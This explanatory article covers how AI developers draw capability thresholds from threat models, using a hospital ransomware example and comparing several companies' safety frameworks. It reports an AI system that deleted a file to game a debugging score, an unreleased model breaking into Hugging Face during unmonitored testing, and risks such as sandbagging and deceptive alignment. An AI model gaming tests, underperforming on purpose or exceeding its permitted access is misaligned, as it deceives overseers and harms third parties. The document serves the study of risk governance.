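# Threat models and AI capability thresholds

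## What a threat model contains and how a threshold is drawn from it

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that pair each threshold with the safeguards it triggers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found three companies with such a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. By February 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had a framework that covers cyberattacks, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

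The usual justification for a threshold is a threat model, which describes a specific harm, the sequence of steps by which an AI model could lead to it, and the conditions that make it more likely. Without a threat model, a threshold is just a test score, and nobody can explain why safeguards should start at that score rather than a higher or lower one.

### The term and its parts

Threat modelling began in software security. An engineer takes a system, such as a payment server, works out who might attack it and where it is weak, and decides which defences to build first. One standard aid is STRIDE, developed by Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder at Microsoft, which sorts threats into six classes, such as tampering and denial of service. Another is the attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways of reaching it branching out below.

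Threat models in AI policy usually treat society as what needs protection and the AI system as the possible source or instrument of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's threat modelling for misuse as a search for concrete, plausible ways people could cause severe harm with a model's capabilities. The older sense, in which the system itself needs protection, still applies to theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). A thief who copies them can then use the model without any of the developer's controls.

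The term "threat model" comes from security, and Koessler and colleagues worry that this origin narrows attention to security risks. Chin (2025) reports in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modeling" instead, because "threat modeling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin agrees with the choice because some AI risks have no clear threat actor, meaning a person or group who intends the harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reserve "threat modeling" for cases with an adversary. Most developers also use it for accidents and for AI systems that act against their developer's intent. A threat model with an estimate attached to each step is a quantified threat model, which many papers call a risk model.

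A full threat model starts with an actor, or with a source of unintended harm. The actor has a target and a method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its scenarios by combining actors, targets and methods and keeping the most relevant combinations. The method requires certain capabilities, some of which the actor already has and some of which a model might supply. Whether the model can supply them depends on access. An outside criminal can't use a model restricted to the developer's staff, but anyone can run one with downloadable weights. The threat model also includes defences, both on the model (refusals, monitoring) and in the wider world (patched software, vaccines). It then sets out the steps in order, called the pathway, and ends with the harm, measured in a unit such as deaths or dollars.

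The writer of a threat model chooses how much detail to include. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) reserves "threat model" for a broad category, such as AI that raises security experts to the level of a state's hackers. It calls a particular instance a "risk scenario", such as one expert with a grudge who uses AI to build malware as advanced as Stuxnet and attacks a nuclear reactor. Broad threat models are hard to test against. A risk scenario gives testers something definite to build, but it leaves out most of the other attacks that the threat model covers.

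### Compute, capability and risk

Product safety standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, following ISO/IEC Guide 51. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this definition for AI to the broader one in ISO 31000, under which risk can include good outcomes. AI policies use three kinds of threshold, which differ in how directly they relate to risk in this sense.

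A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and puts stricter duties on developers whose models exceed it. Developers can forecast training compute early, so the threshold works as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. It works badly as anything more, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute than expected, and many large models may be harmless, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out.

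Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, and reaching one triggers safeguards. Capabilities are a more direct indicator of potential harm than compute is, but a capability is only one of the conditions needed for harm.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation has used them for decades. Under the American rule, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in principle but too immature to rely on for AI, where there is little history from which to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe. Safety frameworks most often use capability thresholds instead, largely because developers can measure capabilities but cannot yet measure risk with much confidence. A few frameworks use a hybrid called an outcome threshold, which specifies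 an intolerable event and is crossed if the model could bring it about.

Many thresholds depend on uplift, the increase in what a person or group can do when they use the model. The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and a comparable group attempts it without. Marginal risk applies the same idea to society. It is the risk that the model adds to a baseline, such as a world that already has search engines, textbooks and other models. A model that recites a public manual may look alarming when assessed alone but add almost no marginal risk. The choice of baseline is disputed, because a baseline that is updated with each competitor's release permits what the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls "risk creep".

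### From a hospital to a test

In a ransomware attack on a hospital, criminals encrypt the hospital's files and demand money for the key. Treatment is delayed, patients may die, and recovery is expensive. Safety engineers use a method called fault tree analysis, in which they start with an unwanted outcome like this and ask at each step what had to happen first.

Treatment stops because staff cannot open patient records or quickly restore them from backups. To cause this, the attackers must have reached the central servers and probably the backups, since access to a single receptionist's computer would not have been enough. They had to move from the first machine to others, called lateral movement, without setting off an alarm. Before that, they needed a way in, perhaps a stolen password or an employee who opened a malicious attachment. Before any of this, they needed the encrypting program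 and a reason to pick this hospital.

The step at which such an attack usually fails depends on who attempts it. Suppose the attackers are a small criminal group with ordinary computer skills. They can buy the program from someone more skilled, and they can easily send hundreds of deceptive emails, of which only one needs to work. But they lack the experience to move through an unfamiliar network unnoticed, and suppose most of their attempts fail there. That step, called lateral movement, is then the bottleneck, the step that most often stops the harm.

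Bottlenecks matter because an attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose the easiest step succeeds 90% of the time and the hardest 5%. Help that makes the easiest step certain to succeed raises the attack's overall chance of success by about a ninth, while help that raises the hardest step's success rate to 50% increases the overall chance tenfold.

Analysts have to find the bottleneck from evidence, and they don't all use the same measure. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a method from Google DeepMind, relies partly on experts' estimates of the resources each phase took in past attacks. As Murray and colleagues describe it, a step counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of the attack's total resources. They lean towards using likelihood of success instead, which they think carries over better to other kinds of harm. The two measures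 can pick out different steps, because a step that takes few resources may usually fail, while a slow and expensive one may be reliable.

What AI help would remove the hospital's bottleneck? An explanation of lateral movement would not, since textbooks contain one. The criminals would need either guidance that adapts to what they find in this particular network, or an AI agent that does the work for them. The second is easier to put as a test:

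> Starting from one compromised computer in a test network with standard, up-to-date security software, the model reaches the central server in at least one attempt in ten without setting off an alert.

For the first, the tester would recruit people with ordinary skills and compare how often they reach the server with and without the model. The one-in-ten figure follows Gekker and colleagues, who use 10% in a similar illustration. It is a judgement and does not follow from the hospital story, though a developer could instead try to calculate the figure from the level of risk it is prepared to accept.

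A different actor would have led to a different threshold. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the attacker is a software developer who works at a critical infrastructure site. Outside reconnaissance and help with ordinary programming hardly matter, because the attacker already knows the site and how to program. Gekker and colleagues also choose lateral movement as the capability to test, but their test starts from an insider's position and requires code that does damage as well as code that spreads.

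### What drops out on the way

Most of the hospital story is missing from the test.

| Part of the threat model | In the hospital case | In the test of the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Small criminal group, ordinary skills | Absent |
| Target | A hospital | A generic network |
| Method | Ransomware | Absent |
| Required capability | Unnoticed lateral movement | Present |
| Access | Whatever the criminals can get | Absent |
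| Defences | Security software, backups, safeguards on the model | Security software only |
| Steps | All, from choosing the hospital to halting treatment | One |
| Harm | Late treatment, deaths, recovery costs | Absent |

These omissions are partly deliberate, because they let a laboratory run the test before release without knowing anything about hospitals or criminals. But the factors missing from the right-hand column can change while the threshold stays the same. If hospitals moved their backups out of attackers' reach, the same capability would do less damage; if the developer made the weights downloadable, it would probably do more. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the general point that a capability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the defences and attackers at the time. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety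 frameworks tend to treat a capability score as the output of a risk model, when it is actually an input.

Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict. The hospital test could also be too lax. Suppose a model can't help an attacker inside a network but writes convincing emails in any language at no cost. If attackers then made ten times as many attempts, each about as likely to fail as before, more hospitals would lose their records, but the test result would not change.

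Some evidence suggests that this matters, although it rests on estimates and not on observed attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, including ransomware, from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage from a success. In seven of the nine, AI raised the estimated risk above a baseline with little or no AI, and no single factor accounted for the rise across the set. They warn against using the exact figures for decisions, and most of the estimates came from language models standing in for experts. If the pattern is roughly right, a threshold based on the chance of success alone covers only one of four routes to harm. Gekker and colleagues allow for this by treating a capability as critical if it lets an attacker scale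 up, removes a bottleneck, or handles the most difficult part of the work. The hospital threat model would therefore need a second threshold for the volume of attacks.

### What a good threshold needs

Gekker and colleagues require a capability threshold to have three properties. It must be reasonably convenient to measure. It must correspond strongly to the threat model, with a justification for why an AI model at that level makes the harm more likely. Experts reviewing the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it.

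Of these, the link to the threat model matters most, because a test of the wrong thing is worse than no test, even if it is convenient and undisputed. In the hospital case, the link is the claim that most attacks by groups of this kind fail at lateral movement. If records of real incidents showed that such groups hire a specialist for that step, the threshold would no longer be justified, however well the test ran. A score can also fail to reflect the capability it is meant to measure. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that compared an AI system's output with the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, returned nothing, and received an almost perfect score.

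Published thresholds are weakest at ensuring that experts agree on whether a model has crossed them. One developer's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on "material uplift" to a non-expert, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the policy does not define how much uplift is material. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same problem with "significant" uplift in its members' cyber thresholds and suggests that the industry agree on a definition. In the hospital test, "standard" security software is also vague. Unless the tester names the products and their settings beforehand, two experts could watch the same run and reach opposite verdicts.

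Gekker and colleagues insist that this argument take place while people are designing the test, because a dispute at that stage is manageable, while a dispute over a finished result can block the decision the test was meant to inform. A company with a model ready to ship also has a strong incentive to conclude that the uplift was not material. Gekker and colleagues prefer capability levels to risk thresholds as the main instrument, partly because capability levels are easier to settle in advance. Koessler and colleagues share this preference for now.

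The discussion so far takes the threat model as given, and the hospital example was easy because the crime was familiar, with a known order of events and many past examples. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can specify and bound the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI, and they find no consensus on the best available method. A company or regulator setting thresholds therefore has to decide which threat models to use and what to do when experts disagree about them.

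## The case for setting thresholds from a few severe scenarios

Most large developers deal with this problem by keeping their list of threat models short. They pick a few scenarios that are plausible and extremely harmful, work out which capability would make each one possible, and test their models for it. They decide which safeguards the capability will trigger before any model has it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls a promise of this form an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the company must have mitigations Y in place or delay release or further development.

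### Why a short list might be enough

A company can manage many AI harms by releasing a model, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. This approach can handle a chatbot's bad tax advice but not a pandemic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that justify special treatment. The model must add marginal risk. The harm must be severe and widespread, with tens of billions of dollars in damage as a rough guide. The pathway to the harm must be credible, even if unlikely. The harm must also arrive too suddenly to stop or be impossible to undo. Few harms have all four features, so a developer can search thoroughly and still end up with a short list of scenarios.

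Deciding in advance also helps with timing. A developer with an if-then commitment can avoid paying for expensive safeguards years before any model needs them, without waiting until a dangerous model is finished to start designing them.

The list of scenarios also doesn't have to be complete to be useful, because some safeguards protect against more than the scenario that prompted them. A company that secures its model weights for fear of bioterrorism also protects them from cybercriminals and from thieves with plans nobody anticipated. Other safeguards are much narrower, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens but not requests for malware.

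### How four companies choose their risks

According to The Decoder, OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Three areas have met these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them Tracked Categories.

For each category of capability it tracks, OpenAI writes a threat model that identifies specific severe harms, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves it. The company then sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards before it deploys the model. A model reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI then requires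 safeguards during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model.

Because of the "measurable" criterion, OpenAI puts dangers that it understands poorly or can't yet test for into its Research Categories while it develops threat models and tests for them. These include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests. It makes sense not to set a threshold that nobody can check, but a model that sandbagged could also appear to fall below the thresholds for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which OpenAI does track. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the 2025 revision. Those who welcomed it praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to threats such as replication.

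Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause harm by such a path. Using the minimal set makes the threshold cautious, because a model can't complete the path without the whole set but may still do no harm with it if the attacker fails for other reasons. As in the hospital case, the set depends on who the attacker is.

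Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired each Capability Threshold with Required Safeguards meant to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. It also required the company to map the threat models behind its thresholds. Anthropic replaced this version when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little skill, and describes threat scenarios that could produce it. It then identifies the capabilities each scenario needs, such as a doctoral-level command of biology. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. Meta has committed to stop development if it can't reduce that risk. Two lower thresholds, high and moderate, depend on how much uplift the model gives.

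Meta judges all this for the form of release it is considering, whether closed, limited or with open weights, so its assessment includes access, which the hospital test in the previous section left out. However, the word "uniquely" sets a high bar, because a model that made an attack far easier might never count as critical if there were other ways to carry it out. Meta also counts only "net new" outcomes, which excludes anything people could already achieve with another company's frontier model.

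| Developer and framework | Starting point | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Five entry criteria | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Foreseeable paths to severe harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
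| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (replaced February 2026) | Thresholds with mapped threat models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; AI research; cyber operations |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Catastrophic outcomes | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |

All four lists include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ on other risks, although the companies were looking for much the same thing. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which OpenAI lacks. Meta covers neither automated AI research nor models that act against their developer. Two careful companies can end up with different lists because "severe" and "plausible" leave a lot of room for judgement.

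OpenAI works with two lists of risks. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework. The law is probably why OpenAI included these two risks, which its own criteria had kept off its main list.

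### Karnofsky's tripwires

By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published thresholds in some detail, but Karnofsky noted that none had explained how it chose them. He did not fault them for this, since they had written ambitious policies quickly. He proposed five criteria for choosing "tripwires", his term for capabilities that should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards.

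A tripwire capability must connect to a plausible threat model, in which a widely available model without special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces. That risk should be hard to reduce to a low level. The potential damage must be very high, with either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The tripwire's description must be clear enough to guide the design of a test, and the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

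OpenAI's five criteria don't include Karnofsky's requirement that safeguards be difficult. He reasons that if a danger has an easy remedy, the developer can apply it and there is nothing to commit to in advance. His damage criterion also refers loosely to likelihood, which partly answers the objection that developers consider severity and ignore probability.

He ends up with six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: the ability to guide a nonexpert through making and releasing one, and the ability to help a moderately resourced state program deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern cyberattacks: the ability to help a similarly resourced state program carry them out, and the ability to find and exploit valuable software flaws much faster. The other two are the ability to make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective and the ability to automate or dramatically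 accelerate AI research.

Whether persuasion is included depends on the exact criteria. An AI-driven campaign to change votes would build up over weeks and might be reversible at the next election, so it could fail OpenAI's requirement that a danger be immediate or irreversible. Karnofsky has no such requirement and includes persuasion.

Karnofsky also proposes that each tripwire come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run and use for a major decision. Most evaluations in 2024 used tasks much easier than anything an attacker would have to do. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy task, but the developer learns little when it passes, because the real task is harder. In the limit eval for his first weapons tripwire, testers would choose a harmless project as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon, and the model would have to coach an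 amateur through it from start to finish.

Such a test would be too slow and expensive for a company to want to run on every model, but it can guide the design of cheaper tests. A cheaper test is well designed if a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit eval. Testers might, for example, ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. If guiding an amateur through the whole task requires spotting such mistakes, then a model that can't spot them is below the tripwire. Once a model passes every cheaper test, the developer has to run the expensive one or assume that the model has crossed the tripwire.

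Trying to specify a limit eval, the hardest test for a capability, also helps expose vague thresholds. If nobody can describe that test, the threshold is probably too vague to enforce. The test task still has to resemble the real one in the relevant ways, which is hard to confirm for weapons because nobody can run the real task for comparison.

### What the published frameworks have in common

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023 and has tracked them since. When METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy. Nine used capability thresholds. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, and eleven described measures to protect model weights from theft. Eight set conditions for halting development.

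Only seven of the twelve expressed an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. If a test underestimates the model, a scenario-based threshold fails without warning, because the developer sees a score below the threshold and carries on.

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common threat models. Some companies also evaluate autonomous replication, advanced persuasion, or deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. Cohere's framework instead covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but not the sudden catastrophes the other companies focus on. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most others describe their thresholds in words.

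The Frontier Model Forum surveyed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, its six members at the time. Analysts may begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI could help cause it, or begin with a model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them. The Forum recommends doing both, and lists forecasting studies, expert surveys, simulated crises and historical comparisons among the methods in use.

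It also found that members generally make two decisions in sequence. They first ask whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If it does, they ask whether they can safely release the model or train it further with safeguards in place, considering how well those safeguards should work and how resilient society is. This partly answers the complaint that a capability score ignores defences, because the second decision takes them into account. But the standards for that decision are loose enough that a company could decide either way about the same model without breaking its own rules. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon that they "appropriately mitigate" it.

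Several of these commitments also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company has verifiably released a comparable model without comparable protections. It must first confirm rigorously that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google has said its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. These clauses are understandable, but they weaken the main advantage of committing in advance, which is to keep commercial pressure at the time from influencing the decision.

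The agreement between frameworks should probably carry less weight than one would expect from the number of companies that agree. The companies wrote their policies within a couple of years of each other, many of them after the same summit in Seoul, and could read the earlier ones before drafting their own. If twelve companies had worked separately and all arrived at biological weapons and cyberattacks, that would be better evidence that these are the right threat models.

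### A low grade, and what it measures

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers gave quotations and reasons to support each company's score on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, for a policy it has since replaced. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

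| Area | Median | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk modelling is part of risk identification, which has the lowest median score of the four areas. The step from an accepted level of risk to a threshold is part of risk analysis, where even a company that combined all the best practices would score only 39%. The weakness therefore isn't only that some companies lag behind others.

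The researchers acknowledge that their grading has limits. They scored what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it has written. They checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and the scoring required subjective judgement. The scores also depend on the criteria chosen. One criterion was a stated maximum risk, expressed as probability and severity, and every company scored below 25% on defining one. A developer that considers such figures premature will automatically lose those marks. To that extent, the low scores reflect a disagreement about method and don't show that developers applied their own method badly.

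Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The researchers observed that frameworks concentrate on predefined categories and lack a process for detecting new threats. This is a serious problem even if one accepts the case for a short list, because a short list is safe only if somebody keeps checking for threats to add.

Choosing categories before analysing them in detail can make this worse. OpenAI's framework provides for a threat model for each Tracked Category, which suggests that it follows this order. A threat model written after the category is chosen can improve the threshold for that danger, but it will not reveal that another danger is missing from the list. Some analysis must still happen earlier, because OpenAI has to judge a danger plausible before adding it to the list. Google DeepMind and Meta describe the opposite order, starting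 from a path or an outcome and working back to the capability, but they too will miss any paths and outcomes they fail to imagine.

### Acting on a rough threshold

The developers' best reply is that they can act on a rough threshold now, while a calculated one would have to wait for reliable estimates of risk. Karnofsky argues that companies should not wait for a full cost-benefit analysis before they commit to safeguards, since they are not waiting for one before they build more powerful systems. Thorough research on every threshold could take years, and by then some of the dangers might be difficult or impossible to prevent. He regards the first thresholds as educated guesses to be revised, and hopes that thresholds will eventually rest on extensive public analysis of the threats.

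OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 was something like a test of this reply. The company had published its first framework in December 2023. It says this was well before its models approached the capabilities in question, and that the framework was meant to guide planning. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released, and paused some of its work on the model. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and required stronger safeguards.

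So a threshold with no probability attached changed what OpenAI did with a valuable product. It helped that OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule the capability out, several weeks before it was convinced that the model had it. A vague threshold is much easier to apply if a developer treats it as crossed when in doubt. However, this is a single case, and most of the account comes from OpenAI itself.

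OpenAI was less prepared to respond to a crossed threshold than to detect one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it did so because models were now approaching or reaching critical levels that were only hypothetical when the framework was written. Astra was one of the two events behind the decision. The other was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, by an unreleased OpenAI model during testing.

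That model was running without monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. The monitoring system checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

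The break-in is evidence against the method as OpenAI practised it, but not against its choice of scenarios, because cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category. OpenAI misjudged the model's ability, and the thresholds did not make up for the error. Version 2 requires security controls during development for a High model, but it requires safeguards against the associated harms during development only for a Critical model. OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical.

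OpenAI has since described revisions that would change how threat models are used. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. In version 2, threat models are mainly used to set thresholds. In a safety case, they would also supply the scenarios that a developer must show are under control for a particular training run with particular safeguards.

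On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. OpenAI said a system far beyond human understanding could be hard to control even if its designers had built it to follow human intentions. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To set common benchmarks, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. A developer could apply the first limit without first deciding whether the model's most dangerous use was a virus, a cyberattack or something nobody had listed.

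## The case for calculating thresholds from an accepted level of risk

Developers shortlist scenarios that could happen and would be terrible if they did. Koessler and colleagues object that a developer learns little from this about how likely the harm is. A model might be able to guide a terrorist towards a toxin while an attack remains unlikely, because hardly anyone who wants to try has access to the model, or because society has strengthened its defences. Thresholds based on possibility alone can also be inconsistent with each other. A company might unintentionally tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons because it has never measured the two in the same units.

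Their proposal reverses the order of work. The company, or a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might decide that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. It then builds risk models of the pathways to harm and uses them to set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit unless the company added safeguards. Settling the criteria before analysing the risks is normal in other fields, and the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe includes it in the planning stage.

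Testers would still measure capabilities much as they do now, but the company could explain why it set the threshold where it did, and other people could check that reasoning. The risk models will be incomplete, since nobody can trace every way a general-purpose technology could cause harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of key scenarios, so a developer that followed their advice might begin with much the same list of scenarios as other developers.

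### Limits in other industries

The American aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. The British nuclear industry has two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators are expected under British safety practice to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule gives operators a reason to keep improving once they are under the upper limit, though critics call it vague.

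These figures are of little use unless the reader knows which harms they cover. American regulators used to set three limits for a rocket launch, of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. Similarly, if an AI company accepts a certain amount of harm from all cyberattacks but has modelled only one kind, it must allot that kind only a share of the accepted harm.

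The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months would suit a company's business cycle, but that limit would leave out a biological weapon, which a terrorist might need several years to develop. They also suggest counting only harms that come directly from developing, deploying or using a model, which would include attacks by criminals but not unemployment caused by AI. Where AI worsens an existing danger, they would limit the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

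### SaferAI's six steps

Koessler and colleagues explain what a risk model is for but don't explain in any detail how to build one. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a six-step method for doing so. They have applied it in depth only to cyberattacks, though they expect it to also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios from the hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and method. They keep those that were common in past incidents and drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military target. They also check that the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI can help an attacker.

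In the second step, they reduce each scenario to four quantities, which multiply together:

> expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps it needs. When the attacker has alternatives, the analyst works out the chance that all of them fail and subtracts it from one. For example, if an attacker independently tries two ways into a network that each work 30% of the time, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

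The third step is to estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. The analysts rely on incident reports, case studies and historical frequencies, and an expert in the field reviews their estimates. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and an expert who can spot a planted error may still miss a mistake he shares with the analysts.

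Next, the analysts need indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do. Uplift trials with human participants are among the most informative, but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that can be run cheaply on any model. They avoid benchmarks on which the best models already score close to the maximum, because those scores no longer show which model is stronger.

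The fifth step connects a benchmark score to the quantities in the risk model. No data do this directly, so the analysts ask experts. Each expert looks at a benchmark task and imagines an AI model that solves this task and easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but mostly fails at anything harder. For malware, the experts are asked roughly how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed in developing the malware. They answer the same question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values between them.

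The question is about a hypothetical model, so the answers can be reused for new models. When a developer finishes one, it can run the benchmark and read off the estimated risk. But the question is hard to answer, because the expert has to infer a model's general abilities from one puzzle and then predict how well criminals would do with them.

To limit individual bias, the experts make their estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them. Each estimate consists of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two values. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from the few people who understand both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models to simulate the experts. In the companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity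 Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues found that human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones, a difference large enough to change the answer to most questions about a threshold.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. A company could use the resulting spread of possible harms to say, for instance, that it is 90% confident the expected damage stays below a certain sum.

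### How finely to divide a scenario

Dividing a scenario into smaller steps can improve the estimates. An expert estimating the chance that a whole attack succeeds has to weigh many considerations at once. It is easier to estimate the chance that a group can write a particular kind of program. Small steps are also easier to match with benchmarks, which tend to test narrow skills, and they show where a safeguard would help most.

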